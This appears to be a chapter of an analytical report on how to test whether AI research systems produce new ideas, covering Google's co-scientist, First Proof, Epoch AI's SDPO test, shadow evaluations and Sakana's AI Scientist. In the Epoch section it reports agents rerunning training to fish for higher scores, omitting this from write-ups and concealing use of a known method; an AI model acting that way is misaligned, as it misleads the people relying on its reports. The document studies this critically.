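Researchers asked the co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs hijack the tails of diverse phages and so reach more hosts, according to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025). Penadés said the system had proposed "the very same hypothesis" that his group had reached through years of research. Some coverage went further, including the podcast notes in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, which credit the system with proposing the hypothesis "entirely on its own".

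New Scientist soon raised an objection in an article reposted as Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* The input had included the group's own 2023 paper, which reported in its title that these satellites spread by stealing phage tails. The writer David Gerard objected more harshly. According to ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), he said that the 2023 paper already included a version of the hypothesis and that the BBC had failed to mention this when it reported the breakthrough.

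Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) describes the input as Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. The group was withholding the results because of a pending patent, so the system could not have read them. But scientists use an introduction to set out which earlier findings bear on the question, and a reference list to identify the relevant papers. Even a bare citation of the 2023 paper would have pointed to tails, and its full text is free online.

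Comparing the 2023 paper with the 2025 one shows how much the system still had to work out.

| Part of the answer | Where it was before the test |
|---|---|
| A particle infects only bacteria that its tail fits | General knowledge in the field |
| cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only tails | Alqurainy and colleagues |
| cf-PICIs occur in many genera | Alqurainy and colleagues |
| They got there by moving between species | Implied by the question |
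| They use tails from phages of different species | Left to infer |
| The capsids leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside | Left to infer |

Alqurainy and colleagues had left open two explanations for the wide distribution of cf-PICIs. Either the satellites could reach an exceptionally broad range of hosts, or they were very old and had diversified along with the bacteria. Asking how they spread across species assumes the first explanation, so the question itself gave away part of the answer.

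If a satellite travels with a borrowed tail and reaches many species, it must borrow either one tail that fits them all or different tails for different species. Tails usually fit a narrow range of bacteria, so the second is the natural guess. Other explanations were possible, because DNA can also pass between bacteria by other routes, such as direct contact between cells.

The tailless capsids in the last row of the table are the more surprising part, and He and colleagues present them as a new biological entity. When Gottweis and colleagues summarize the match, they mention the hijacking of diverse tails but not capsids that leave the cell without any. The match is therefore clearest for the part of the answer closest to the 2023 paper.

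### Replies to the objection

Penadés accepts much of the objection. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, and the system "was able to put everything together". Costa similarly says, in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, that AI could synthesise the available evidence and direct scientists to the most important questions and experiments. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information to create new knowledge. But she called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

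Both sides agree that the system combined pieces of published work, but they disagree about how much credit that deserves. The answer depends on whether a skilled person would readily have seen the link. Penadés's own group were the most skilled people available, and the evidence about them is mixed. New Scientist reports that in 2023 they thought the satellites could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. On this account, the assumption held them back, and the co-scientist may have reached the right answer because it missed the apparent limitation. The team also said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work.

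He and colleagues describe a different order of events. They had found cf-PICIs in many host species, hypothesised that the capsids could join the tails of phages other than the helper, and then did the experiments. Scientists often tidy up the order of events in their papers, so this is weak evidence. If it is right, though, the group spent much of its time proving the idea, and comparing those years with the system's two days compares testing a hypothesis with proposing one. The popular comparison with ten years is even less fair, because the co-scientist started with the 2023 paper, while the group had to do the research for it.

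A better reply is that, according to Penadés, his team tried several other AI systems already on the market and none produced the answer. If the hints had made it obvious, at least one of them should have found it. But he adds that some failed even when given the paper that described the answer, so the failures of those particular systems are weak evidence that the inference was hard.

Penadés said that the four hypotheses below the top one on the list all made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. Gottweis and colleagues assessed all five and write that some "opened new research avenues" in their laboratories. That specialists found the ideas worth their time is evidence that the ideas are important, but not that any of them is true. If experiments confirmed the one that the group had never considered, it would be better evidence of a contribution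 than the match was, because the group could hardly have hinted at an idea it didn't have. Somebody else's paper might still contain the idea, though.

### How much a match should change anyone's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the hints matter so much. It compares two explanations of how the system answers such a question. The system may derive the answer by working out the missing link from the biology, or it may echo its input, rewording ideas found there and occasionally matching the right answer by luck. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a match if the system derives, divided by the chance of a match if it echoes. Multiplying the odds that it derives rather than echoes by this ratio gives the updated odds after a match.

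Suppose an observer starts 20% confident that the system derives its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Weak hints in the input include only the fact that the satellites occur in many species, while strong hints add that the satellites need only the tail from a phage.

| Invented figures | Weak hints | Strong hints |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if the system derives | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of a match if it echoes | 2% | 40% |
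| Likelihood ratio | 15 | 2 |
| Odds after a match | 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Confidence in derivation after a match | 79% | 33% |

Strong hints make a match more likely under both explanations, but they help an echoing system far more. If an observer starts out 20% confident that the system did more than echo, a match therefore raises that confidence to 79% without strong hints but only to 33% with them.

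The other arguments fit into the same calculation. If the observer concludes from the failures of rival systems that an echoing system would match only 20% of the time even with strong hints, the ratio rises to 4 and the confidence to 50%. The ratio also depends on the rule for counting a match. If a match by any of five independent guesses had counted, the chances in the weak-hint column would be about 83% and 10%, and the ratio would fall from 15 to about 9.

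The real case resembles the strong-hint column for the idea of diverse tails, and the weak-hint column for the idea that capsids collect their tails outside the cell. A record of the co-scientist proposing the second idea would be much stronger evidence than the match that Gottweis and colleagues summarise. Nobody knows the real percentages, but researchers can estimate them by running the same question with and without the hints, in tests designed in advance with sealed answers.

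### The *Nature* paper and Robin

*Nature* published the Google team's main paper on the co-scientist on 19 May 2026, more than a year after the preprint. The paper doesn't change what the input contained in 2025, and nobody can now repeat the gene-transfer test cleanly, because the answer is in print and newer models may have trained on it. On this question, the paper adds two projects that had no hidden answer to match. In one, the system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory. In the other, it searched for new drug targets in liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver.

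According to a Nature Asia press release (2026), the co-scientist also elucidated a major genetic mechanism behind antimicrobial resistance. This overstates the system's role in the gene-transfer work, because Penadés and Costa's group had established the mechanism experimentally before the system proposed it.

In the leukaemia and fibrosis projects, experiments could show whether a suggestion worked, so the main doubt is whether it was new. Gerard objects that researchers had already studied the drugs as treatments for liver fibrosis. If correct, this makes the drugs' targets less surprising, but it does not by itself show that anyone had identified those targets before. Google DeepMind (2026) announced access for individual researchers when the paper came out, which should let people outside the company try the system on their own unpublished results.

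On the same day, *Nature* published a paper on Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which cells at the centre of the retina slowly die. It proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People carried out the experiments and Robin analysed the data. The leading candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. According to Nature Asia, nobody had previously proposed the candidates for this disease. The FutureHouse team says the drugs still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

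Ripasudil blocks the enzyme Rho kinase. Eye researchers had already tried other Rho kinase inhibitors on cultured retinal cells and in animal models of wet macular degeneration, the form in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Pairing ripasudil with the dry form can still be new, but it is much less clearly non-obvious, because a specialist who knew the work on the wet form might well have thought of trying the same class of drug on the dry one.

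## Tests that hide a known answer from the model

Penadés and Costa's test of the co-scientist came about by chance, and its input contained strong hints. Other researchers have since designed such tests on purpose. They choose a question that people have already answered, hide the answer from the model, and see how far it gets. Some use unpublished work, while others use work published after the model's training data ends and cut off its internet access.

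A model that passes such a test has at best rediscovered the answer, since people had it first. In Boden's terms, the idea is P-creative (new to the model) but not H-creative (new in history), unless the model finds a route that nobody had taken. But passing the test gives a reason to think that the model derived the answer. The Aletheia team lacked such a reason when it called four Erdős solutions "independent rediscoveries".

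### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each question, and had never put the proofs online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers encrypted and released readable versions about a week later.

They had first tried about twenty candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, and dropped any question for which a model found an earlier answer they had missed. This screening carried a small risk of exposing the questions, because Google kept the chat data for three days and OpenAI for thirty, even with sharing for training switched off.

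First Proof covers only the last stage of research, when the question and the framework already exist. Abouzaid and colleagues use Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture to illustrate the earlier stages. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change. First Proof does not test for work like Thurston's or Hamilton's. A new approach to a fixed question is still a conceptual contribution, though, so a proof can contain one.

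The Harvard Mathematics Department reported that the February entrants together solved at least six of the ten problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed at least five of its own proofs were right. How much people had helped is much less clear. OpenAI said that its staff had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems and had passed proofs between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. It acknowledged that this process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a report that several other submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues, and objects that such help broke the rules. The organisers had not enforced any rules, so the February score measures what people and models achieved together.

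For the next round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs that call public models many times and check their work. Each system had up to 24 hours and no human input. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and a solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. The people who contributed the problems also wrote down in advance what was new in their own proofs, how the proofs worked and how hard they had been to find.

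| Round | Who ran the systems | Grading | Solved by at least one entrant | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The entrants | Informal online discussion | At least 6 of 10 | No official count |
| June 2026 | The organisers | Expert referees | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | The organisers | Expert referees | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

ProofCouncil, a harness from a team led by researchers at ETH Zürich, was the best system in both June and October. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, solved seven problems in October for $36, while ProofCouncil spent $1,888. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none.

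The size of the improvement since June is uncertain because each round uses only ten problems, all of them new. If the problems were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a system's true success rate would be about 35% to 93% after seven successes, and about 56% to nearly 100% after nine. The problems were not chosen at random, however. When choosing the June problems in April, the organisers used weaker models to screen out candidates with a standard solution, and those models solved none of the final ten. The scores therefore probably understate how often these systems would solve an ordinary research lemma of the same length.

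### Borrowed proofs and different proofs

One of the June problems shows that even when a test hides the answer, a closely related result may already be public. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper can form a Möbius band only if its length is more than √3 times its width, settling a conjecture that had been open for almost fifty years. For First Proof, he replaced the smooth paper with a surface made of flat triangles so that no system could simply quote his theorem. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the new version fairly quickly, while somebody who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

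Three systems solved the problem, and all of them adapted Schwartz's published argument. One reused his terminology and the labels B, T, D and H without citing him. The systems still had to identify his paper as relevant and rework its proof for a different kind of surface, which takes skill. But his central idea was already in print, so their success isn't evidence that they could have come up with it themselves.

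A problem from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had a different outcome. It involves non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each weight has its own coin, which lands heads with probability p, and the total is the sum of the weights whose coins land heads. This total is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

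This can fail with three equal weights. If p is 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only when at least two coins land heads, because one head contributes a third. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. The difficult cases have p at most 1/3.

Milojević and Sudakov's main idea was to link the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers must have a non-negative sum. This let them use a known partial result on the conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil never made the connection, although one of its tools was the same conjecture in a slightly different form. The referees passed its proof, which covered p = 1/k, a case other mathematicians had already handled, and p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which appears to be new.

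A grader checking for the human idea would have failed that solution. First Proof's referees gave most weight to correctness, so a solution based on a different idea could pass. They also passed one system's solution to a problem about random processes, which took a different approach from the human one and impressed them. That solution is better evidence of a new idea than a match would have been, because its approach was new to the people who knew the problem best.

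The systems are still weak at crediting earlier authors. In October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees now score attribution separately from correctness, so a correct proof can lose marks for not naming its sources.

### A training method published too late for the models

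Epoch AI instead hid the answer by using one published too late to be in the models' training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two agents had to invent a better way of training language models. The test compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had published in January.

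Developers often train models on code and mathematics by having them attempt problems and giving each attempt a single score, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. Hübotter and colleagues noticed that many training environments also produce useful text, such as error messages. In SDPO, the model goes back over its attempt with this feedback and predicts what it should have written at each point. SDPO then trains the model to make those better predictions without the feedback.

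Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each agent had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and write up the result. Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, an agent that reached 55 would have half the gain.

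On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that did not come from the method, the share fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

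Such reruns can have a large effect. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above their average. In the example above, that would look like 15% of SDPO's gain without any new idea. The write-ups also described the methods in detail as if they were new, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents' own reasoning had drawn on. Anyone who relied on the write-ups would have been wrong about both the size of the gain and how new the methods were.

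By the time Epoch finished, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were available. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of memorising its details, so testing them could not show whether they would have invented the method. Astra partially reimplemented SDPO and got the highest score of any model. Its account did not mention SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

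These runs are still useful as a control. Neither newer model matched the original paper's score, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. An agent that can't reproduce a method from its description would also have scored badly if it had thought of the method itself. A lack of ideas therefore can't fully explain the low scores of Sol and Fable 5. To find out whether a model lacked the idea or couldn't carry it out, a tester can run the same model with and without the answer. If it does well only with the answer, it lacked the idea.

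### Two unpublished questions, graded by their authors

Unlike the work Epoch gave its agents, much research has no single number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed "shadow evaluations" for this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, without suggesting any promising approach, and asked people who had written the paper to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

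They did this with two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such models can fail when new data differ from their training data, and the task was to design a detector for these shifts.

The agent in both main runs was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional money for GPUs and full access to the web. It read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault it met. It began with sensible ideas, which the human authors said resembled their own early approaches.

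The problems began when the agent first tested those ideas. In the persona project, it planned to compare three methods over about two days, but settled on one after five hours. In the detector project, it rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, with more than four days left, and then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. It had relied mostly on artificial shifts in the data. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the human paper, called that conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

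The authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found the experiments "bizarre" and thought the results looked like choices made after the fact. The reviewers also complained about hand-picked data and writing that hid what the agent had done. They gave the persona paper three out of four for originality, so novelty was not its main problem. One result did interest them. Other researchers had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

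Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. They found no significant attempt to inflate results in the Opus runs. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Epoch's agents did not, possibly because they had a score to beat. The study's two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail at open-ended research, and the study is more informative about how they fail.

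### Who can grade the answer

Researchers who produced a hidden answer know the question better than anyone, but they are not neutral. Africa and Nguyen had spent months on their own methods and knew that an AI had written the papers they judged. They also co-authored the study that reports their verdicts. Some members of the study's core team have argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose this as a possible bias.

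The reviewers probably didn't reject the papers out of preference for their own approach, because the agents had started with similar ideas. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them no matter who reviewed them. The AI tools that reviewed the drafts raised many of the same objections, but this is weaker support than it seems. The agent's own review tool never accepted a draft of either paper, and nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

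First Proof only reduces this problem, because its referees knew that all the solutions came from AI, though not which system had produced each one. One referee on the Möbius problem was evidently Schwartz himself, who found it "pretty shocking" that a solution cited other papers on the subject but not his. He had a personal interest, but he was also the person most likely to recognise the borrowed argument. The organisers limited the effect of such reactions by ruling that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however poor its citations. A test of whether graders mark AI work down would have to include human work and hide which is which.

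Grading with a model would avoid a personal stake in the answer, but AI reviewers can be too generous. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agent's own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human authors rejected without hesitation.

### Hints in the question, and answers that expire

Even when a test hides the answer well, the question reveals something about it. Schwartz's problem was to prove that √3 is the limit, so the systems did not have to discover the number. Entrants also knew that a short proof existed, which researchers usually don't know when they start. The model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture had neither kind of help.

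The choice of question also favours the kind of answer people found. Epoch's agents could use any method, but they were scored on a measure that SDPO was already known to do well on. An idea that improved something else would have earned little or nothing. In the gene-transfer test, only the hypothesis that matched Penadés and Costa's result counted as a success, although the system had also suggested one their group had never considered. Graders can allow for this by judging a different answer on its merits, as First Proof's referees did, but doing so takes much longer than checking for a match.

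Each test also becomes unreliable once its answer is published, because later models may have trained on it. First Proof publishes its problems and solutions after every round, and the persona paper is now public. Testers therefore need new questions for later models, but Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. If a later model scores higher, the new questions might just have been easier. Testers could check this by also giving each new set to an older model, for as long as its developer keeps it available. First Proof plans its next round for the first half of January 2027.

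## The AI Scientist's papers before peer reviewers

Kirgis and colleagues picked reviewers who already knew the hidden answer. The Tokyo company Sakana AI had run a more ordinary test in early 2025, when it sent a workshop at a machine learning conference three papers that an AI system had written without human edits. The papers went through peer review alongside other people's work, and one received scores high enough for acceptance. Sakana AI announced it as the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review, and *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026.

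### From idea to manuscript

Sakana AI calls the system the AI Scientist. It does research on machine learning, because a computer can run that field's experiments from start to finish. The first version came out in 2024 and works as follows, according to Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the *Nature* paper:

1. A person supplies a working program that trains a small model on a standard task.
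2. A language model proposes research ideas that build on the program, and rates each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.
3. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, in up to ten rounds, and discards ideas that look too similar to published work.
4. A coding assistant changes the program, runs up to five experiments and tries to repair any errors.
5. The system writes up the results in a conference template and searches for papers to cite.
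6. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, grades the manuscript.

The second version doesn't need the starting program. A person gives it a broad topic, and it searches the literature while drafting a short proposal (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*). It then writes its own code and tries many variants of the experiment in parallel. These form a tree, and a language model chooses which branches to extend. Another model, which can interpret images, checks the graphs.

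The workshop papers came from a setup that used two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code and GPT-4o to give feedback. By the time of the *Nature* paper, the team had moved to OpenAI's o3 for ideas and Claude Sonnet 4 for code, and the Automated Reviewer's scores had risen with each generation of models. The faults described below are therefore those of early systems, and a current agent may have fewer of them. The evidence that human reviewers missed some of those faults is less dated.

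### Known techniques with a "novel" label

The first independent test of the original version was Beel, Kan and Baumgart's *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). They gave the system a simple program for recommending films and asked for ways to reduce its energy use. The system also required example ideas, so they supplied two that were already in the literature. The system came up with ten more and labelled all twelve "novel".

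At least four were not. One was micro-batching, a well-documented way of training a model on small groups of data at a time. Another was e-fold cross-validation, one of the two examples. Cross-validation tests a model by training it several times, holding back a different part of the data each time, and the e-fold version adjusts the number of parts to save energy. Semantic Scholar, the database that the system searches, had papers using exactly that name, but the system's manuscript on the method cited none of them. Unlike the hospital's "residual echo", e-fold cross-validation would have turned up in a keyword search.

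Beel and colleagues had seen the system reject ideas in earlier trials, so it did not approve every idea. Twelve ideas on one topic are too few to estimate an error rate.

The rest of the work was also poor. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts with a median of five references, and four of those manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. But each manuscript cost only about $6 in model usage, and they thought many reviewers who read one superficially would struggle to tell it from human work.

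### Three papers among forty-three

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was part of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. It invited papers on the limits of deep learning, including reports of ideas that had failed.

People made several choices before reviewers saw any papers. The second version of the AI Scientist produced about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to ask for practical applications and got about twenty more. They picked three ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit.

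Lu and colleagues argue that the selection affected only the cost, since the same papers would have existed without it. That is a fair reply about who wrote them. But the team chose the three papers for coherence and scientific quality, which reviewers also look for, so they were not typical of the system's output. The team says the trial was meant to show whether the system could get a paper through review, not how often it would.

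The reviewers knew in advance that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. (One line in Yamada and colleagues' paper says that the reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards, but the rest of that paper and the *Nature* paper contradict this.) One of the AI Scientist's three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the threshold.

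The team had agreed with the organisers to withdraw any accepted paper, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated work belongs in the scientific record. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers therefore skipped the final stage, in which they review the reviews and could still have rejected the paper. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

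This workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. Three ordinary submissions, each with a 70% chance of acceptance, would have had about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one acceptance and about a 22% chance of one or none. One acceptance out of three is therefore what a slightly below-average set of workshop papers might get. The main conference accepted 32% of its submissions, and the team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for it.

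### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper was about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned to add and to multiply should, for example, be able to work out a longer expression that uses both. The AI Scientist proposed adding a penalty during training:

training loss = prediction error + λ × change in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next

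The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which was meant to help the network combine what it had learned by making its representations smoother. On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty made no significant improvement and sometimes made learning worse. A *Nature* editorial, reposted as The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026), called the finding "unusually underwhelming" and explained that the journal was interested in how the work was done.

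Yamada and colleagues reviewed the paper and its code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. If that is the share of test problems that also appeared in training, a network could get more than half of them right from memory, without generalizing. The paper also misinterpreted one of its graphs, and another graph contradicted its claim about which network did better. It credited the LSTM, a standard type of network, to a 2016 textbook instead of to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997.

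The paper was also unclear about what the penalty applied to. Readers could easily conclude that it smoothed the LSTM's hidden state, the running memory that the network carries from one symbol to the next. In the code, it smoothed the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the symbols. Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. The more favourable of the two, who gave a 7 and was fairly confident of the assessment, praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, which the experiments did not do. The other gave a 6 and chose a confidence level that the form defines as quite likely not having understood central parts of the paper.

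Neither review names an earlier paper with a similar method, although one exists. In 2017, Stephen Merity, Bryan McCann and Richard Socher published temporal activation regularization, a penalty on large changes in an LSTM's hidden state from one step to the next. The penalty as the reviewers understood it was therefore not new, but testing it on compositional generalization could still be, because the 2017 work used it to improve language models. One reviewer asked for more related work, but to support the penalty rather than to check whether someone had already proposed it.

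### Experts who went looking for copies

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in natural language processing to assume that AI-generated research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the sources. Of the 50 documents, ten were showcase papers from the first AI Scientist. The other 40 were research proposals from a generator built by Chenglei Si and colleagues, including four that Si's team had published as examples.

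The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They then emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers and adjusted the scores based on the replies.

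| Documents that the experts first scored 4 or 5 | Number out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Source authors confirmed a 4 or 5 | 12 |
| Source authors lowered the score to 3 or less | 6 |
| Source authors could not be reached | 6 |

Confirmed cases make up 24% of the documents, or 36% with the unconfirmed ones included. If the authors who did not reply had agreed as often as those who did, the figure would be 32%. Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were confirmed cases, and two of those had a score of 5.

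One of Si's example proposals shows why such copying is hard to spot. "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" described a way to estimate how unsure a language model is. Each part of the method corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, who confirmed the match. Their weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items are connected, appeared in the proposal as a "resonance graph". Experts in Si's own study had read the proposal without noticing the match.

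Gupta and Pruthi attribute this to the instructions. Reviewers asked to rate novelty read the document and judge whether the idea seems familiar, whereas reviewers asked to find the source must translate the new terms back into standard ones, search for them, and compare the methods step by step. Most reviewers don't have time for this, and an unfamiliar name gives them little reason to start. Memory is also a poor safeguard in a large field. If each of three reviewers independently has a 10% chance of having read the source, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of them has.

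Telling people to expect plagiarism can also make them overestimate it. The source authors lowered a third of the scores they checked, which suggests that the experts did overestimate it, and the source authors themselves had an interest in finding that others had used their work. More seriously, the study had no control group. The experts did not search human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that AI systems copy more than people do.

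The word "plagiarism" also overstates the evidence. The experts considered only papers from before the generator's training cutoff in April 2024, so its training data could have included them, and the generator also retrieved papers while it worked. But a match in method does not show whether the idea came from training, retrieval or independent rediscovery. It does show that the idea was not new, which anyone can check by comparing the two documents.

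### Whether more elaborate agents copy less

*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, January 2026) tested whether agents that work in several stages avoid this fault. The paper describes the fault as a problem of single-step prompting, which is a misreading, because Si's generator had six stages and the AI Scientist also has several.

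One study compared five AI workflows for writing research proposals. The first repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft, and two others imitated the AI Scientist and Google's co-scientist. The fourth used GPT-5.1 to split the question into smaller ones, and the fifth used Gemini 3 Pro to look for gaps across many abstracts at once. Six experts each rated one anonymous proposal from every workflow on a scale from 0 to 5.

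| Workflow | Mean novelty |
|---|---|
| Self-criticism | 2.17 |
| AI Scientist imitation | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.83 |
| Co-scientist imitation | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.17 |

These averages depend heavily on who did the rating. The published scores for each field match the averages only if two experts rated manufacturing and one rated each of the other four fields. The general AI expert gave the self-criticism proposal a 4 and the GPT-5.1 proposal a 3, while the biotechnology expert gave them a 1 and a 4. Removing the climate expert's scores would put the co-scientist imitation first, and removing the general AI expert's scores would put Gemini first.

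More judges would make the ranking steadier but wouldn't show whether the proposals were copied. Saraogi and colleagues asked how original each proposal seemed, and neither they nor the experts searched for sources. The experts who rated Si's proposals for novelty had missed the copy of Lin's method. The high scores could therefore reflect either little copying or well-disguised copying, so they don't support the conclusion that such workflows can reduce plagiarism.

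### What an acceptance is worth

Reviewers often disagree even on the questions they do consider. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which made the same decision on 73% of the papers. Most papers are rejected, so even two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Lu and colleagues use the results as a benchmark for their Automated Reviewer.

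Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs on a par with human reviewers. They base this partly on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on papers that deserve acceptance and on papers that deserve rejection. They score human reviewers by treating one committee's decisions as correct and comparing a second committee's decisions with them. They score the Automated Reviewer against ICLR's actual decisions, in this case on 2025 papers that the model could not have seen in training.

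| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that should have been accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that should have been rejected | 17% | 52% |

The averages are equal, but human reviewers rejected half of the good papers, while the program accepted half of the bad ones. Lu and colleagues note that the two conferences also had different submissions. Newer versions of the AI Scientist received higher scores from this lenient program, so the scores are better evidence that the papers improved relative to one another than that they reached any particular standard.

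The workshop scores show that the system could write a paper that three researchers found clear, relevant and apparently sound. They are weaker evidence that the paper was sound, because somebody discovered the overlapping data only by examining the code.

Acceptance reveals very little about whether a paper's idea is new. It would be evidence of novelty only if reviewers accepted new ideas more often than disguised old ones. Reviewers who don't recognise the source have no reason to score a copy lower, and they may even prefer it, since a published method has already been shown to work and an untried one often fails. A second committee with the same instructions would probably miss the same copies. To check for prior art, a conference could give one reviewer per paper the task that Gupta and Pruthi set, and ask any suspected source's authors to compare the two methods.

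## Blinded comparison of human and AI research ideas

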